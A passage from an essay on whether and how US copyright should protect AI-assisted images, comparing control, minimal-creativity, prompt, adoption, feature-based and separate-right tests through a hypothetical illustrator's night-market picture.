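Lee takes one of his arguments from patent law. The Constitution mentions authors and inventors in the same clause, and inventors can patent things they discovered by accident, even if they only later understood what they had made. In 1952, Congress rejected the idea that an invention must come from a "flash of creative genius". Lee finds it odd that authors, who usually have a lower standard to meet, should face stricter rules about how they work. But a patent protects a useful idea that someone has worked out in detail,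 so an inventor can have others build the invention. Copyright does not protect ideas, so courts have good reason to ask whether the author also supplied the expression.

His example of birdsong is more persuasive. The House committee report on the 1976 Copyright Act says that a person who records birdcalls may have a copyright in the recording, although nobody controls what the birds sing. Authors therefore don't need to control everything in a work. But the committee wrote that in such a case "only the record producer's contribution" might be copyrightable. By analogy, the illustrator would have a copyright in her choices but not in what the system added.

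Lee also points out that the title character of "Zarya of the Dawn" looks the same in 24 pictures, partly because Kris Kashtanova kept putting the actor Zendaya's name in the prompts. This is good evidence that the results were not random, but weaker evidence of authorship, because Kashtanova chose a face the model had already learned rather than designing one.

Lee's test treats text differently from pictures. A person can get copyright with a 60-word prompt for a picture, but not with a 60-word prompt for a short story unless they also write some of the story's words. Lee explains that every sentence is an arrangement of words, so protecting arrangement in prose would amount to protecting the prose itself. That is a sensible reason to be strict about text, but a picture is likewise an arrangement of shapes and colours, and the generator supplied most of those too. In his 2026 paper on vibe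 coding, Lee says that people can also author software through the way they structure a program's modules or its screen displays.

The low threshold is less alarming because the copyright in a prompted picture would be thin. A rival could still paint or generate the same scene from scratch.

### Protecting the prompt

Courts could instead look for creativity in the prompt. Lemley (2024), in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down*, thinks a limited version of this approach makes sense, because writing a good prompt can take real creative effort. (He discloses that he represents Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in copyright suits.) But he warns that because the user mostly supplies ideas and the AI supplies the expression, copyright would cover only "a few peripheral elements on the border between idea and expression".

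Copying would also be hard to prove. Courts usually infer it when the defendant had access to a work and produced something similar. But similar prompts can produce similar pictures without copying, and someone who copies a prompt word for word may get a quite different picture. Lemley concludes that courts would have to give less weight to similarity and more to whether the defendant saw the prompt, which its writer has usually kept private.

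A rival could also study the illustrator's picture and write a new prompt to imitate it. Lemley thinks this would arguably be lawful, but he thinks a rival who reconstructed her exact prompt from the picture would probably infringe by using it. That result is strange because the rival would have copied words they never saw.

These are good reasons for copyright not to protect the prompt itself. They are weaker reasons not to protect the features of the picture that the prompt determined, since a court can compare those features with the rival's picture in the usual way. Copying would still be hard to prove if both pictures came from the same generator.

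### Adoption and a separate right

Under the adoption argument, the illustrator became the author when she picked one output and accepted it as hers. Ginsburg and Budiardjo accept adoption only for people who also made the work or directed its making. They retell Plutarch's story of a painter who couldn't get the foam on a horse's mouth right, threw a sponge at the painting in frustration, and produced the effect he wanted. He could adopt the splash because he was already painting the picture. But a police officer who searches security footage and finds a clear image of a suspect does not become the image's author.

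The illustrator did more than the officer, because her prompt caused the 200 pictures to exist. But her choice among them conveyed less than eight bits of information, by the arithmetic used earlier for Jason Allen's prompts. If adoption alone were enough, someone who typed "love" and liked the result would own it as fully as a painter owns a painting.

Congress, but not the courts, could instead create a separate right for mostly machine-made work that expires sooner than copyright. Nobody would then have to decide whether the user was an author. Congress created separate rights for computer chip designs in 1984 and boat hulls in 1998, but the Copyright Office says there is too little experience with either to draw lessons for AI. The Consumer Technology Association told the Office that such rights either become obsolete quickly, as it said the chip right had, or create new uncertainty about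 copyright. The United Kingdom already gives some computer-generated works a shorter copyright.

### What each test gives the illustrator

The table assumes that the illustrator can prove how she made the picture and that the rival has no defence such as fair use.

| Test | What she can protect | What a rival can copy | What a court needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, as the Copyright Office applies it | The painted fifth, and perhaps the arrangement of the whole | The generated parts on their own | What the picture looked like before and after each edit |
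| Conception and execution | The painted fifth | The generated parts | Whether she controlled how the system made the picture |
| Minimal creativity | The painted fifth, and a thin copyright in the whole picture | The same scene, painted or generated afresh | Which elements she chose, and whether the choice was creative |
| Protection for the prompt | The painted fifth, the prompt's wording if it is creative enough, and a few features that come from it | A similar picture made with a different prompt | Both sides' prompts, and whether the rival had seen hers |
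| Adoption | The whole picture | The idea of the scene | That she generated the picture and accepted it |
| A separate, shorter right | The painted fifth for the full term, and the rest for a few years | The generated parts, once the shorter right ends | When she made the picture, and who the statute says owns the right |
| No protection for machine output | The painted fifth | Everything else | Which parts she painted |

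In the first row, copyright in the arrangement is doubtful because she regenerated only three regions, and the Office generally won't protect an arrangement of two or three elements. She would have to rely on how the painted figures relate to the rest of the scene.

The choice of test doesn't matter if the rival copies the whole picture. The Authors Guild gives the example of a poem with two AI-generated lines. If someone reprints the whole poem, a court would compare the copy with the poem minus those two lines and still find infringement. Similarly, anyone who sells prints of the complete night market has copied the girl and the lanterns, so the illustrator should win under every test in the table.

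The tests lead to different results if the rival crops out the girl and sells the rest of the image, with the old man, the balcony and the flooded street. The illustrator would win under adoption, and under a separate right that hadn't expired. She might win under Lee's test if the part the rival sold was large enough and included enough of her choices. She would probably lose under the other tests.

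### Why courts should look at features

The Office is right to ask what the person controlled, but it is wrong to give one answer for prompts in general, because some prompts determine much more of a picture than others. A court could instead ask where each disputed feature came from.

The illustrator's 199 rejected pictures would be useful evidence. If the old man leans out of a window on the left in 190 of the 200 pictures, the prompt very likely put him there. If his face is different every time, the face came from the noise and the model. The court would then have to decide whether the features she determined amount to expression. "An old man at a window" is an idea, but a specific combination of many such details might be expression.

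In this case, she would probably get little more than she would from the Office. A 60-word prompt that fixes six or seven features might earn a thin copyright in the combination, or nothing. The approach would make more difference to someone who specified forty features and got them, or who made forty successive edits in plain English. Under its general finding, the Office could deny that person copyright even if they had a complete record of their choices.

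Lee objects to this kind of case-by-case review, citing Justice Holmes's 1903 warning that judges should not decide which pictures deserve copyright. But Holmes was worried about judges' taste, and a judge can ask who put the old man at the window without deciding whether the picture is good. Lee's stronger objection is that such review is impractical, because phones and editing programs now use AI on ordinary photographs. One Google phone, for example, can swap in a better version of a person's face. Lee quotes the scholar Zachary Cooper, who says regulators are attempting "a seemingly impossible audit of the creative process" for nearly every artwork.

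Courts need to examine only the works people sue over, and often only the features the defendant copied, so they can avoid the impossible task of auditing every artwork. The Copyright Office has a harder job because it has to decide applications before anyone knows which features will matter. It could reasonably keep using short disclaimers and leave the details to the courts.

### Do creators need the incentive?

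Copyright encourages people to produce works but limits everyone else's access to them, as the International Center for Law & Economics noted in comments on AI policy. If a picture takes a minute to generate, the public gains little by offering its maker decades of exclusive rights. Lee cites an estimate that people generated fifteen billion AI images in one year, when nobody could count on owning them. As with AI-generated music, people evidently didn't need the prospect of copyright to produce images in bulk.

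That estimate doesn't show whether people would put more work into each image if they could own it. An illustrator who spends a week on the night market picture needs to be paid for that time, and a publisher may hesitate to buy a picture that competitors can partly copy. Lee argues that his test would encourage people to contribute more, because one-word prompts would get no protection. But the same reasoning favours a stricter test, which would require people to contribute even more. Neither side has shown how users respond to the rule. The best argument for protection is that it rewards specific choices, which is another reason to tie it to the features a person determined.

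### Could a few users claim millions of images?

A low threshold might let someone write one good prompt, generate a million pictures, and threaten to sue anyone who later published something similar. That number of pictures is realistic. Lee mentions Autoglyphs, an art project whose non-AI program could create billions of different works.

He answers that a thin copyright would stop only near-identical copies, and that pictures generated without any minimally creative human choice would have no copyright. It is also lawful to create the same thing independently, and the mass claimant would have to register a US work before suing over it.

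These limits would probably defeat most such claims in court, but people often settle to avoid the cost of litigation. An artist who receives a demand letter may not have saved the files that would prove independent creation. A test based on adoption would create the greatest danger, because a claimant could accept thousands of pictures. A test based on features would be safer, because a person who ran one prompt a million times could claim at most the features the prompt fixed, not the differences among the pictures.

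### Disabled creators

The illustrator's strongest claim comes from painting by hand, which some artists can't do. If courts gave hand-made changes much more weight than spoken instructions, an artist who directs every detail by voice might own less of the work than one who can paint. An association of Christian publishers raised this concern with the Copyright Office, describing AI as a tool for artists who can't hold a paintbrush.

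The Copyright Office answers that its rules already allow the use of AI as a tool. That answer works well for a writer who uses speech software, because the writer's words are the expression. It works less well for a picture made from spoken instructions, because the Office would treat those instructions as prompts.

However, disabled artists need a standard that doesn't depend on how they carry out their choices, not a lower one. If an artist says "move the lamp to the left of her hand" and the lamp moves there, a court can credit that placement as it would if the artist had dragged the lamp with a mouse. An adoption test would also help disabled artists, but only by giving everyone ownership of details they never chose.

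### Competition with human artists

Withholding copyright from AI-generated work may help human artists by making that work less profitable to sell. But it also makes the work free to reuse, and a free picture may take more business from an illustrator than one that costs £20. One commenter warned that American artists could be swept away by "a public domain flood" of cheap AI content from abroad. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the arguments on both sides are mostly predictions.

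The effect is clearer where people are paid from a shared pool. The Mechanical Licensing Collective distributes certain US streaming royalties to owners of musical works. In 2023, the Copyright Office told the Collective that musical works without human authorship don't qualify under the licence it administers. If adopting AI output were enough for authorship, someone who generated thousands of songs could claim from the same pool as songwriters. This is a good reason to require a real human contribution, at least for music.

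Contracts can protect human artists too. Lee points to the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the film studios, which says that AI can't write or rewrite literary material and that studios can't use AI material to reduce a writer's credit. The agreement protects the union's members whatever courts decide about authorship, but a freelance illustrator usually doesn't have one.

### Uncertainty and concealment

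The adoption test would be the easiest to apply, because publishing a picture almost always means accepting it. Refusing protection for all machine output is nearly as clear in theory, but courts would still have to find out which parts the machine made. Lee's test would settle more disputes about whether copyright exists, but courts would then have to decide how close a copy must be to infringe. The feature test's main drawback is that its results are the most uncertain. A company that needs to know today whether it will own a logo should have a person design the important parts.

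A strict rule also rewards people who hide their use of AI. If the illustrator is honest, her registration covers roughly the fifth of the picture she painted, but if she claims to have painted everything, it covers the whole picture, and the examiner may never find out. The temptation to lie grows with the gap between what honest and dishonest applicants get. Lee's test narrows that gap by giving honest applicants a thin copyright in the whole picture, and under adoption applicants would have no reason to lie.

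An artist who conceals her use of AI takes a risk if she ever sues, because the defendant can demand her files and she may lose the registration. But many artists register pictures and never sue, so the risk won't deter everyone. The likelihood of concealment is a reason to credit prompted features when the evidence supports them, but it isn't a good enough reason to give people rights in work they didn't create.

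### What Congress might do

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that courts and the Office can resolve these questions "without the need for legislative change." The Office had considered several proposals. Ryan Abbott, Stephen Thaler's lawyer, suggested a presumption that an AI system's owner is the author of its output. ASCAP, which represents songwriters and music publishers, wanted the law to specify that a mostly human work keeps its copyright despite an insignificant use of AI. The Office thought existing law already covered that kind of use, but it left open recommending a change if new problems arose.

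As of early December 2026, no known bill would change who counts as the author of an AI-assisted work. Well-known bills on AI and creative work deal with other problems. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and the TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether a developer trained a model on their work.

If the Office is right that the Constitution requires a human author, Congress could not extend copyright to output without one. Lee notes that Congress could still consider a separate right for such output under its power to regulate commerce. He worries that if courts treat the Office's entire control test as a constitutional rule, Congress will lose the power to choose a more generous test. The judges in *Allen* can avoid that result by relying only on the Copyright Act, as the D.C. Circuit did in *Thaler*.
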